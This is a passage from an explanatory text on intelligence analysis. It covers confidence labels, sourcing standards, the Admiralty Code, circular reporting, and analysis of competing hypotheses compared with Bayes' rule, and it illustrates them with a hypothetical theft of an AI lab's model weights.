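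Which part of a confidence level matters depends on the decision. In classical decision theory, no part affects a single bet made now, because a 50% chance is worth the same whether it comes from a coin toss or from ignorance. Responsiveness to new information affects whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that when officials first told President Obama, in autumn 2010, that Osama bin Laden might be living in Abbottabad, he asked them to collect more intelligence. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more, and delay increased the risk that the occupants would leave. Obama ordered the raid even though estimates still differed, with the head of the CIA's bin Laden team putting the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, putting it at 60%.

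A lab's board is in a similar position when it considers an expensive change, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If a month's review of access logs could move the estimated chance of theft from 15% to 5% or 40%, the review is probably worth doing first, with some cheap precautions in the meantime. If the uncertainty is about a foreign government's plans, the board may learn nothing by waiting another month.

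### Whether readers keep the two apart

Experiments suggest that people do not read the usual confidence labels as intended. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, 41 of whom were intelligence analysts. If readers treat confidence as separate from likelihood, a lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities they consider possible and leave its centre roughly unchanged. In the experiments, the confidence labels shifted the centre more than they changed the width. Experts and non-experts both made this mistake, although the sample of analysts was small.

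Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested whether better formats would help. In two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, people read about three overseas military operations, gave numerical estimates, and said whether they would approve or delay each one. Some saw only the probability words, while others also saw a table of probability ranges, a table in which the ranges varied with the confidence level, or such a range printed after the word. The numerical formats helped people interpret the probability words but not the confidence levels, even when the ranges already took confidence into account. In a third experiment, with 510 participants, telling people the source of the analyst's uncertainty made their approval of the operation match the confidence level more closely.

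Friedman and Zeckhauser got more encouraging results by leaving the labels out. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, for instance, participants read that the chance that the hostages were in a compound was either 60% or 75%. They also read, in ordinary sentences, whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether more study could change their view. The researchers varied these four items at random, and each affected at least two of participants' four answers about what to do.

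The participants also combined the items sensibly. They most favored waiting when further study might help, and otherwise were still hesitant to act on a disputed judgment. On a seven-point scale, agreement that leaders should gather more information averaged between 5.2 and 5.3 when the analysts expected that further study could change their view, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When the analysts did not expect this, the average was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed.

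In a second experiment, 1,000 people from an online labour platform made political forecasts and rated each one on five-point scales for the three parts of confidence. They gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed by at least three points 25% of the time. The differences followed patterns across questions, so they were not just the result of careless answers.

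These were surveys about imaginary or low-stakes cases, and real decisions involve many other pressures. Still, like Duke's third experiment, they suggest that readers can use an explanation of what makes an estimate weak. On this evidence, "we have not seen the lab's logs, and they could change our view" is more useful than a rating of "low confidence". An analyst who has to give a confidence level should always add the reason for it.

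### Agencies that disagreed about COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is an example of agencies publishing confidence levels without likelihoods. In August 2021 the US agencies released a short summary of a review that President Biden had ordered. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, and the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation later confirmed that this was the bureau's judgment. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree on either explanation.

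Counting these judgments as five votes to one would be unsound, as would giving the one vote extra weight because of its higher confidence level. "Most likely" shows which explanation an agency preferred, but not whether it put that explanation at 55% or 90%. The agencies also shared much of their evidence and differed mainly in how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both, so the five matching judgments were not independent. The Energy Department (in 2023) and the CIA (in 2025) later came to favour a laboratory origin, each with low confidence. Those facts alone do not show how far their estimates had moved.

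The 2021 wording arguably broke the directive too, since it put a confidence level and "most likely" in the same sentence. But the agencies did follow another part of ICD 203, under which analysts should bring significant differences between agencies to their customers' attention. Averaging their views into a single moderate-sounding judgment would have hidden from readers how widely the agencies disagreed.

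### Endnotes, descriptors and summaries

Confidence depends on the sources, and a separate directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), tells analysts how to describe them. It applies to the types of product that each agency lists, and it has three main devices for describing sources.

Analysts have to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly, and whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. The note gives the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier for finding the document. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not just to show how much they looked at. A reader can therefore assume that each numbered note supports something in the text.

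A *source descriptor* is a short account of what makes a single source strong or weak, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its expertise or the age of its information. It should normally appear in the main text. Analysts take the descriptor for an intelligence report from the report itself and must point out and justify any substantial change. They may write their own for public material. Compare "a security company reported that intruders reached the lab's storage servers" with "a security company that the lab had hired, and that examined the servers' logs itself, reported that intruders reached them in March". The second version shows that the company had good access, and also that it had a motive to please its client.

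The *source summary statement* covers the sources as a group. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. Analysts should use them to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, the sources that matter most to the key judgments, the points on which sources corroborate or contradict each other, and any specialist knowledge used in the assessment. Without a summary statement, someone reading a report with twenty endnotes would probably not learn that its main judgment depends on two of them.

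ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record, for at least a year, of any source their analysts cite that may change or disappear, such as a web page or a telephone call. This rule is useful to anyone who follows AI companies, because company statements about incidents often first appear as web pages, and a later edit may remove a detail that a judgment relied on.

Agencies must also remove the sourcing information from any covered product before they publish it. A published government warning about theft from AI labs may therefore include a confidence level but not the source endnotes, so outsiders cannot check whether the sources justify that confidence.

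### Rating a report from A1 to F6

ICD 206 calls for descriptions in words. Many military and intelligence organisations, including NATO, also rate individual reports with the *Admiralty Code*, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War. The code combines a letter for the reliability of the source with a number for the credibility of the information.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
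|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter should reflect the source's record, and the number should reflect how well the claim fits other information. A good source can pass on a doubtful story, which would make the report a B4. F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for a grade, as with a first message from an unknown person who claims to work at a lab, so they are not the worst grades.

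In practice, raters do not use the two scales independently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review a 1968 study that found raters mostly gave matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3, and a 1978 study that found signs that raters used the source's reliability as a clue to the credibility of the information. If so, the number often repeats the letter, and a report with high grades on both scales may deserve a high grade on only one.

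People who receive the codes also interpret them inconsistently. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) had US Army captains choose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, based on differently rated reports, such as an A3 and a C1. The captains also gave a probability for each code. For a third of the comparisons, a captain's probabilities either contradicted his choice or favoured neither camp. Nearly all of the captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

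A 2023 experiment, which Kelly and colleagues also describe, asked analysts to judge the accuracy of the same rated information twice. Their two answers were closer together when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. The code was least dependable where having two scales should help most. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason to put an explanation beside any mixed rating, such as "usually reliable, but this claim contradicts the lab's own logs" beside B4.

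### Several reports from one origin

The top credibility grade requires confirmation from another source, and a rater can easily mistake *circular reporting* for confirmation when several accounts trace back to the same origin. Suppose a lab notices odd traffic on its network and hires a security company to investigate. The company publishes a report saying that state-backed intruders reached the servers that hold the weights. A newspaper repeats the claim and attributes it to two people close to the investigation. A government agency then issues a warning based on the company's report, and the lab cites the warning as confirmation. All four accounts come from a single analysis of the same logs.

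Counting repeated reports as independent ones can create false confidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that intruders reached the model weights, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a report of this type is four times as probable if they did (80%) as if they did not (20%). The first report multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 9, or 88%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 31%, and an analyst who treats them as independent will wrongly move from "unlikely" to "very likely".

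Sources often overlap without being copies. Three security companies that studied the same logs separately would catch each other's mistakes in reading them, but a flaw in the logs themselves would mislead all three. Suppose each company still has a 20% chance of a false report, and half of that chance comes from flaws that would mislead all three. If the intrusion did not happen, the chance that all three report one is then just over 10%, almost all of it from the shared flaw. If it did happen, and each company has an independent 80% chance of reporting it, the chance of three reports is about 51%. The three reports therefore raise the odds about fivefold and bring the probability to 36%, only five points higher than a single report would.

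ICD 206 offers some protection against counting the same evidence twice, because it tells analysts to cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. An analyst who follows this rule would cite a security company's report rather than a newspaper article based on it. But the rule alone would not reveal that three companies had used the same logs, since each company's report is original. To find that out, the analyst has to ask who first observed the event described in each source, and how. The shared logs belong in the source summary statement, as part of the discussion of which sources corroborate each other.

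### A source summary for the working question

An outside analyst judging whether a state will copy a lab's weights would have roughly four kinds of source: incident reports by security vendors, disclosures by the companies, interviews, and government reporting that she has not seen. Her summary statement might read as follows, with invented details:

> *Our judgment relies mainly on incident reports by security vendors and on public statements by the AI companies. The vendors examined some of the affected networks themselves, but they choose which cases to publish and they sell protection against the threats they describe. The companies know their own systems best and have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little. Two vendor reports matter most to our estimate of what attackers can do. Both draw on one lab's logs, so we count them as a single source on what happened there.*
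>
> *We interviewed six current and former security staff at three labs. They agreed that too many employees could reach the weights, which supports the vendors' account. They disagreed about whether a lab would notice a large file leaving its network. Three had left their jobs more than a year earlier. A specialist in network forensics checked our reading of the technical evidence.*
>
> *Governments probably hold reporting on the intentions of foreign services that we have not seen. We did not count two public government warnings as confirmation, because both cite the vendor reports. We found no reliable source on attempts that failed or that nobody detected.*

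The sources in this example are better on capability than on intention, and the estimate requires both. The analyst could have moderate confidence that skilled attackers can reach the weights but low confidence in her figure for the year, which depends on how many attempts a state will make. If she gave one confidence level for the whole assessment, a lab's board might doubt the part it could act on. Separate levels also show where further work would help most. The lab could settle the disagreement about large files by having its own testers try to copy one out, but it would probably have to wait for a government to share what it knows about a foreign service's intentions.

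## How analysis of competing hypotheses works

A source summary describes how good the evidence is, but an analyst still has to decide which explanation the evidence favours. For example, she might search news reports, court records and company statements and find no public confirmation that a particular state stole a particular leading lab's weights. The state's hackers may not be good enough, or they may have succeeded unnoticed. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known structured technique for choosing between such explanations.

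Richards Heuer of the CIA devised analysis of competing hypotheses. In *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”* (2007), he said he had done so more than twenty years earlier, to analyse deception. The standard description is *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer wanted to correct what decision analysts call satisficing, in which an analyst picks the answer she already suspects, finds that the evidence fits it and stops, without noticing that most of that evidence fits other answers too. His method has eight steps.

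### Building the matrix

The analyst begins by listing the hypotheses. Heuer recommends doing this in a group and writing down every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is, because people working from their own first ideas tend to miss some. He thought more than seven would be hard to manage. For the missing theft, a group might settle on four:

1. The state cannot do it.
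2. It can, but it has not tried.
3. It did it, and nobody detected the theft.
4. Somebody detected the theft and kept it quiet.

Analysts may drop a hypothesis at this stage if evidence shows it is wrong, but not merely because no evidence supports it. No evidence here points to an undetected theft, but a well-hidden theft would leave little evidence.

In the second step the analyst lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but does not. Heuer's example of a failure to do this is India's nuclear test in 1998. US agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. But they had spotted its preparations in 1995–96, and American pressure had stopped that test, so India had good reason to hide the next one. An analyst who had listed the hypothesis "India will test and conceal its preparations" would have had to ask whether she could expect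 to see any sign of them. Heuer advises asking the same question whenever an analyst is tempted to write "there is no evidence that".

The third step is to draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, rating how consistent one item is with every hypothesis. Heuer used pluses and minuses and left the notation to personal preference. A common version is a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). The following matrix is an illustration with invented evidence:

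| Evidence | Cannot do it | Can, has not tried | Did it undetected | Detected, kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public confirmation of a theft | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| The state has breached comparably defended firms | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The lab's own testers copied a large file out unnoticed | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Companies in that state keep distilling the lab's model | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

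The testers' success counts slightly against "kept quiet" because a lab that misses its own testers would probably have missed a thief. The distillation item counts against both kinds of theft because companies with a stolen copy would have less need to train on the model's answers.

Analysts work along the rows to find diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that the patient is ill but not with what. The absence of public confirmation fits all four hypotheses, so it is undiagnostic and helps very little in deciding which is true.

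### From minuses to a report

The fourth step is to refine the matrix by rewording the hypotheses and deleting evidence that does not help distinguish between them. The analyst moves the row on public confirmation to a separate list, so the fact that prompted the exercise does not affect the scoring. She may also notice a missing hypothesis, that the state tried and the lab stopped it. No evidence in the matrix separates this from "has not tried". Heuer suggests considering whether to merge hypotheses that cannot be told apart on the evidence, so the analyst merges these two by rewording the second hypothesis as "can, but has not done it".

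In the fifth step, she works down the columns for the first time, adding up the negative ratings. The totals are −3 for "cannot", 0 for "can, but has not", −1 for "undetected" and −2 for "kept quiet". The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first, which here is that the state could steal the weights but has not done so.

Positive ratings do not count because, in Heuer's view, analysts can easily compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Evidence that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis is rarer and more informative. He took this approach from the scientific practice of trying to refute hypotheses, though he conceded that the scientific method does not fully apply to intuitive judgment. He also called the count of minuses a rough ranking. An analyst who disagrees with the ranking has probably left something out and should add it.

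The sixth step tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items. Here the distillation ratings rest on the assumption that the state would share stolen weights with its companies. If an intelligence service kept them to itself, both ratings would become 0, and "undetected" would tie with "can, but has not" for first place. If the reports of earlier breaches were wrong, "cannot" would rise from last place to joint second. Most of the ranking therefore depends on these two doubtful points, which are the ones to check first.

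The seventh step is to report how likely each hypothesis is, because readers may need a plan in case the most likely one is wrong. In the eighth, the analyst lists the developments that would change her mind. For example, if the lab suddenly moved its weights to an isolated network without explanation, the "kept quiet" hypothesis would become more likely. Listing these developments in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

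### What the scoring discards

Because ACH ignores positive ratings, it can rank the wrong hypothesis first. Suppose hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 against five items of evidence, and hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A fits four items very well, while B fits only one, and weakly. But ACH counts only A's −2 and B's −1, so it ranks B first.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ratings stand for. Suppose +2 means that the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis were true, +1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is the product of the five figures:

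- for A, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066
- for B, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026

The evidence then favours A by 2.5 to 1. If −2 means 2% instead of 10%, the evidence favours B by 2 to 1, but ACH gives the same answer in both cases.

The theft matrix has the same weakness. It rates the testers' success as strong support (+2) for "undetected" and neutral for "can, but has not". Neither rating is negative, so the item does not affect the choice between the two hypotheses. Yet if the testers had an 80% chance of succeeding at a lab that had already lost its weights without noticing, and a 40% chance at a lab that had not lost them, their success should double the odds of an undetected theft relative to no theft.

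Heuer's appeal to refutation is also weaker than it looks. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it, since one black swan disproves "all swans are white". Intelligence hypotheses are usually about particular events, such as that a certain state stole a certain model, and a single contradictory report rarely rules them out. The analyst therefore has to weigh the evidence for and against each one.

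"Can, but has not" has a further advantage under ACH because it gives an analyst almost nothing specific to expect. A state that has done nothing leaves no traces, so there is little for the evidence to contradict. A more specific hypothesis, such as "detected and kept quiet", implies secrecy agreements, worried lawyers and perhaps a leak, and the analyst marks a minus against it for each sign that is missing.

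### The same question by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule uses all the evidence. The analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis. For each item of evidence, she estimates how probable it would be if each hypothesis were true, multiplies that by the hypothesis's current probability, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Heuer came close to this when he suggested that analysts could replace the pluses and minuses with these estimates. A British manual, which Davies and Gustafson (2017) describe in *Weighing the Evidence*, also has analysts fill the cells by asking how likely the report would be if the hypothesis were true.

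The figures below are illustrative. The analyst starts by giving each hypothesis the same probability, then judges that the absence of public confirmation is certain if there was no theft, 95% likely if a theft went undetected (a defector or a foreign service might still reveal it) and 90% likely if the lab kept a theft quiet.

| | Cannot do it | Can, but has not | Did it undetected | Detected, kept quiet |
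|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of no public confirmation | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that item | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Chance that the state has breached comparable firms | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both items | 8% | 32% | 31% | 29% |

The silence hardly changes the probabilities. The breaches cut the probability of "cannot" from about 26% to about 8%, but they do not help the analyst choose among the other three hypotheses. These results match the matrix on which evidence is diagnostic, and they also show how diagnostic it is.

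The calculation also shows which guess most needs justifying. A 90% chance of keeping a theft quiet assumes that employees, investigators and officials would nearly all stay silent. If the chance is only 30%, the probability of the "kept quiet" hypothesis ends at 12% instead of 29%, and the lack of a public report becomes useful evidence against it. A row that an analyst deletes from an ACH matrix as undiagnostic may therefore matter a good deal once she considers how large the probabilities are.

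### Where the analysis starts

In the Bayesian table, the two hypotheses that involve a theft end up with a combined probability of 60%. An analyst should not believe this figure, because it depends on how she divided up the possibilities. She gave all four hypotheses equal starting probabilities, and two of them involve a theft, so she assumed a 50% chance of a theft before looking at any evidence. If she had split "can, but has not" into "has not tried" and "the lab stopped it", each of the five hypotheses would have started at 20%, and the chance of a theft at 40%.

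ACH has no step for the base rate, which is how often something happens in the relevant class of cases. Without one, a far-fetched hypothesis competes on equal terms until evidence counts against it. Davies and Gustafson think French military intelligence used a forerunner of ACH around 1939, when officers listed Germany's possible courses of action and kept each one until definite information ruled it out. The only account they know of comes from Kenneth Strong, a sceptical British officer who complained that the French were often reluctant to give up even glaring improbabilities.

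An analyst can get better starting figures by asking a chain of questions. She might give the state an 80% chance of being able to steal the weights, a 15% chance of having done so if it is able, and a 40% chance that somebody would have noticed a theft. These invented figures give 20% for "cannot", 68% for "can, but has not", 7.2% for "undetected" and 4.8% for "kept quiet". The same two items of evidence then raise the chance of a theft from 12% to about 13%, far below the 60% in the table. Almost all of the difference comes from the starting figures, which an ACH matrix does not include.

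### Vague ratings and repeated evidence

Analysts who fill in an ACH matrix also lack a clear definition of "consistent". One may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. These two probabilities can be very different. If the state had stolen the weights, heavy network traffic that night would be very probable, but heavy traffic on a given night hardly makes a theft probable. A third analyst may only mean that the item fits the story.

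Teaching experience suggests that such differences can change the result. At Brunel University, Davies and Gustafson have students use ACH software to judge six British human sources on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. The students' ratings usually lead to "no weapons", but occasionally to the opposite conclusion.

The same exercise shows how easily an analyst can count the same evidence twice in a matrix. Four of the six sources said that Iraq had weapons, but one of the four was mainly passing on reports from another, so the true count was three to two. The matrix doesn't reveal this overlap, because the analyst rates each row separately. In the theft example, if three reports of the state's earlier breaches all came from one investigation and she gave each its own row, the "cannot" hypothesis would receive −6 instead of −2.

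Bayes' rule does not solve this by itself, as the repeated reports of an intrusion showed. The analyst still has to estimate how probable each item is *given the items she has already entered*, as with the steps of an attack.

### Why analysts might use it anyway

The strongest defence of ACH is that it records the reasoning, whatever the score. Two analysts who disagree about the theft can compare matrices and find that they differ on one cell, perhaps because one assumes that an intelligence service would share stolen weights and the other does not. They can then look for evidence on that point. Heuer reported in 2007 that many CIA users liked ACH best for understanding disagreements with colleagues, and that pointing to the matrix made the arguments less personal.

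He also hoped that a shared online version would bring out disagreements before agencies settled on their positions. Any participant could add an item of evidence, and all the others would then have to rate it. This could bring out disagreements even if the scores were wrong.

The technique also makes it hard to skip the alternatives. An analyst with four columns to fill has to consider "kept quiet" at least once per row, even if she finds the idea silly. This partly meets ICD 203's standard on analysing alternatives. According to Heuer, analysts who use ACH commonly give the alternatives more weight and become less sure of their first answer. This helps an overconfident analyst, but it makes the judgment worse if the first answer was right and well supported. Heuer also claimed that the procedure raises the odds of a correct answer. That claim needs experiments to support it, and Karvetski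 and Mandel (2020) noted in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH had received little empirical testing.

### Attempts to repair the scoring

The best-known software for the method came from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), whose researchers worked with Heuer. *ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) explains that the software uses letters instead of numbers, from CC (very consistent) to II (very inconsistent), and gives each item a low, medium or high weight as a rough proxy for its quality. An I on a medium-weight item counts as one point against the hypothesis and an II as two. High weight doubles the points and low weight halves them. The weights account for unequal evidence, but the score still leaves out consistent evidence.

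A second scoring method in the same program multiplies instead of adding. Each I on a medium-weight item multiplies the hypothesis's score by 0.85, each II multiplies it by 0.85 squared, or about 0.72, and the program rescales the scores so they total 100%. For the theft matrix, with every item at medium weight, this method gives "cannot" 19%, "can, but has not" 31%, "undetected" 27% and "kept quiet" 23%.

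These figures depend on the program's default of 0.85, which the analyst never assessed, so they should not be read as probabilities even though they look like them. An II on a medium-weight item makes the evidence only about 1.4 times as probable under a hypothesis it fits as under the one marked II. In the Bayesian table, the breaches were four times as probable if the state was capable as if it was not. Heuer and colleagues said that the method is not a true Bayesian model and warned that repeated evidence or missing hypotheses could make its results misleading.

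A fully Bayesian version can still use the matrix and add up the scores for each hypothesis. Each cell holds the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, so each one-point difference between two hypotheses doubles the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one. The earlier breaches score −2.3 under "cannot" and −0.3 under the others, and this two-point gap divides the odds of "cannot" by four, as in the table. The analyst enters base rates as an extra row at the top. Favourable evidence also counts, because probabilities of 90% and 30% receive different scores even if an analyst would have called both "consistent".

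Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) discuss another version, ACH-SL, as part of research on formal models that can handle deception and unreliable sources. It uses subjective logic, which represents an opinion as a base rate and three values that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The analyst calculates a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the belief. With a base rate of 50%, an opinion of 0.6 belief and 0.4 disbelief gives 60%, and so does one of 0.3 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.6 uncertainty. The likelihood is the same, but the second opinion rests on less evidence, a distinction similar to the one ICD 203 makes between likelihood and confidence.

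All these repairs require more of the analyst. Heuer and colleagues defended the simple method by arguing that a sound calculation needs many conditional probabilities that analysts seldom have. For example, nobody can say with much authority whether a lab that suffered a theft would have a 90% or a 30% chance of keeping quiet about it. But an analyst who leaves the figure out still has to decide whether silence counts against a theft, and if she deletes that row from the matrix, she is assuming that it doesn't.

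## What experiments found when analysts used competing hypotheses

Heuer's claim that ACH raises the odds of a correct answer is hard to test on real intelligence problems, because the answer often stays secret or unknown. Researchers therefore use invented problems with a right answer. The most thorough of these trials, by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, dates from 2018. Karvetski and Mandel built on it in a later experiment.

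### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The participants were fifty British intelligence analysts about to take a training course, who were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to take the ACH lesson first and then work through all eight steps in the experiment. The other 25 could work as they liked and took the lesson afterwards. The researchers did ask this second group to weigh all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives, so the experiment did not compare ACH with pure intuition.

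All fifty analysts read about a man from an imaginary region called Zuma, whose four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population. Two tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The text gave the share of each tribe that had each of 12 attributes, such as a job, a religion or fair skin. The man had six of the attributes and lacked the other six. To rule out deception, the researchers said he had taken a truth serum. Each analyst then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe, that he was friendly and that he was hostile.

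The researchers used these figures to calculate an answer by Bayes' rule, starting from each tribe's share of the population and updating it on all 12 attributes. From the smallest tribe to the largest, the resulting probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46%, and 31%. The researchers assumed that, within a tribe, having one attribute made no other attribute more or less likely. The task did not require this assumption, known as naive Bayes, but they saw no sign that the analysts had assumed anything else.

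An analyst's error is the average gap between her four tribe probabilities and the calculated ones.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four tribe probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Total for "friendly" and "hostile" (should be 1) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the attributes | 0.68 | 0.17 |

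Only the difference in the last row is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 lower with ACH to 0.11 higher. With 25 people in each group, a trial would detect a true difference as big as the observed one only about a third of the time. The experiment therefore cannot establish that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for inexperienced analysts on this sort of task.

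Neither group did well. The analysts beat random guessing, which would have had an average error of 0.33. But an analyst who ignored all 12 attributes and repeated the tribes' population shares would have had an error of about 0.10, and one who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 0.14. The researchers acknowledged that a trial is unlikely to detect a difference between methods when nearly everyone uses the information badly.

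The totals fit what psychologists call the *unpacking effect*, in which people assign more total probability to the parts of something than to the whole. The totals were close to 1 when analysts judged only "friendly" and "hostile", and far above 1 when they judged the tribes one at a time. This is a difficulty for ACH because the method begins by splitting the possibilities into as many hypotheses as the analyst can think of.

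### Useful clues, poorly used

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated how useful each attribute was for identifying the man's tribe. The researchers compared these ratings with how much knowing each attribute improves the chance of naming the right tribe, and the ACH group's ratings matched much more closely. That supports Heuer's idea that working along the rows of a matrix brings out the diagnostic evidence.

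The better ratings did not lead to better answers. In the group without ACH, analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). In the ACH group the two were almost unrelated (−0.10). The researchers had not predicted this and wanted the test repeated. Their tentative explanation is that ACH makes analysts compare the hypotheses on one item at a time, then combine the items with a crude count of minuses. An analyst could know which attributes mattered and still have no sound way to turn that knowledge into a probability.

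A second paper, by Dhami, Belton and Mandel in 2019, examined how analysts used information in the same experiment, according to Karvetski and Mandel. The two papers therefore provide one sample of fifty, not two independent trials. The 2019 paper covers what the analysts wrote down while they worked. In the group without ACH, 80% rearranged the text into a matrix much like Heuer's. In the ACH group, most broke his rule by counting evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it. Analysts in the ACH group were also less likely to use the tribes' population shares.

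According to these notes, most of the analysts who were free to choose their method drew up a matrix, and most of those told to follow ACH ignored its scoring rule. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of a short course and an instruction to follow it than about the scoring rule. The neglect of population shares is the more worrying finding for anyone judging a theft of model weights, because the answer there depends mostly on how likely each explanation was at the start.

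### Correcting the answers afterwards

The researchers also tried to improve the answers without changing how the analysts worked. One method, *coherentization*, replaces a set of estimates that breaks the rules of probability with the closest set that obeys them. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30%, a total of 120%, the method takes five points off each to bring the total to 100%, leaving 15, 25, 35 and 25%.

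This cut the average error of all fifty analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each figure by the total, which anyone can do on paper, did slightly better, with an error of 0.13. The ACH group gained more because its totals were further from 1, and after the correction the two groups differed by only 0.01. Most of the apparent harm from ACH therefore came from inflated totals.

Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its original level. Most of that gain came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

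The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it looks, because the error fell by a similar amount when the researchers put random numbers through the same procedure. Random answers that add up to 100% drift towards 25% each as more of them are averaged, and 25% each happens to be a fairly good answer to this problem. If the right answers had been 90, 8, 1 and 1%, answering 25% each would have had an error of about 0.33. Averaging the analysts' answers did capture some real information, because larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not. Still, the corrected and averaged answers of all fifty analysts were only about as accurate as those of someone who had read only the population shares.

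### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

Heuer designed the matrix to stop analysts favouring the answer they already suspect, so a fair test should also look at bias. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 employees of a research company three explanations to choose from for the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. Half of the participants had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years.

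The participants read 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the explanations. Twelve took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve read without a matrix and rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers had arranged the items so that the first two batches favoured ramming and sabotage, while the evidence as a whole, by the researchers' own ratings, favoured friction. Someone who held on to an early favourite would end up with the wrong explanation.

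ACH did not reliably loosen that hold. Ramming ended with the most points in both groups, 36 out of 100 with ACH and 43 without. Friction rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other, but individual scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more favourably they tended to rate the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 for the ACH group and 0.36 for the others. Participants gave evidence more weight when it supported their favourite explanation, for example rating an item that supported it +2 and an equally strong item that supported a rival +1. They rarely mistook evidence against their favourite for evidence in its favour.

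The results differed by experience. Among people who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of these four subgroups had only five or seven people, too few to conclude that ACH helps novices but not professionals. The researchers also treated nine correlated observations from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The 2008 journal article of the same title by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues reports the same experiment, so it should not count as a second trial.

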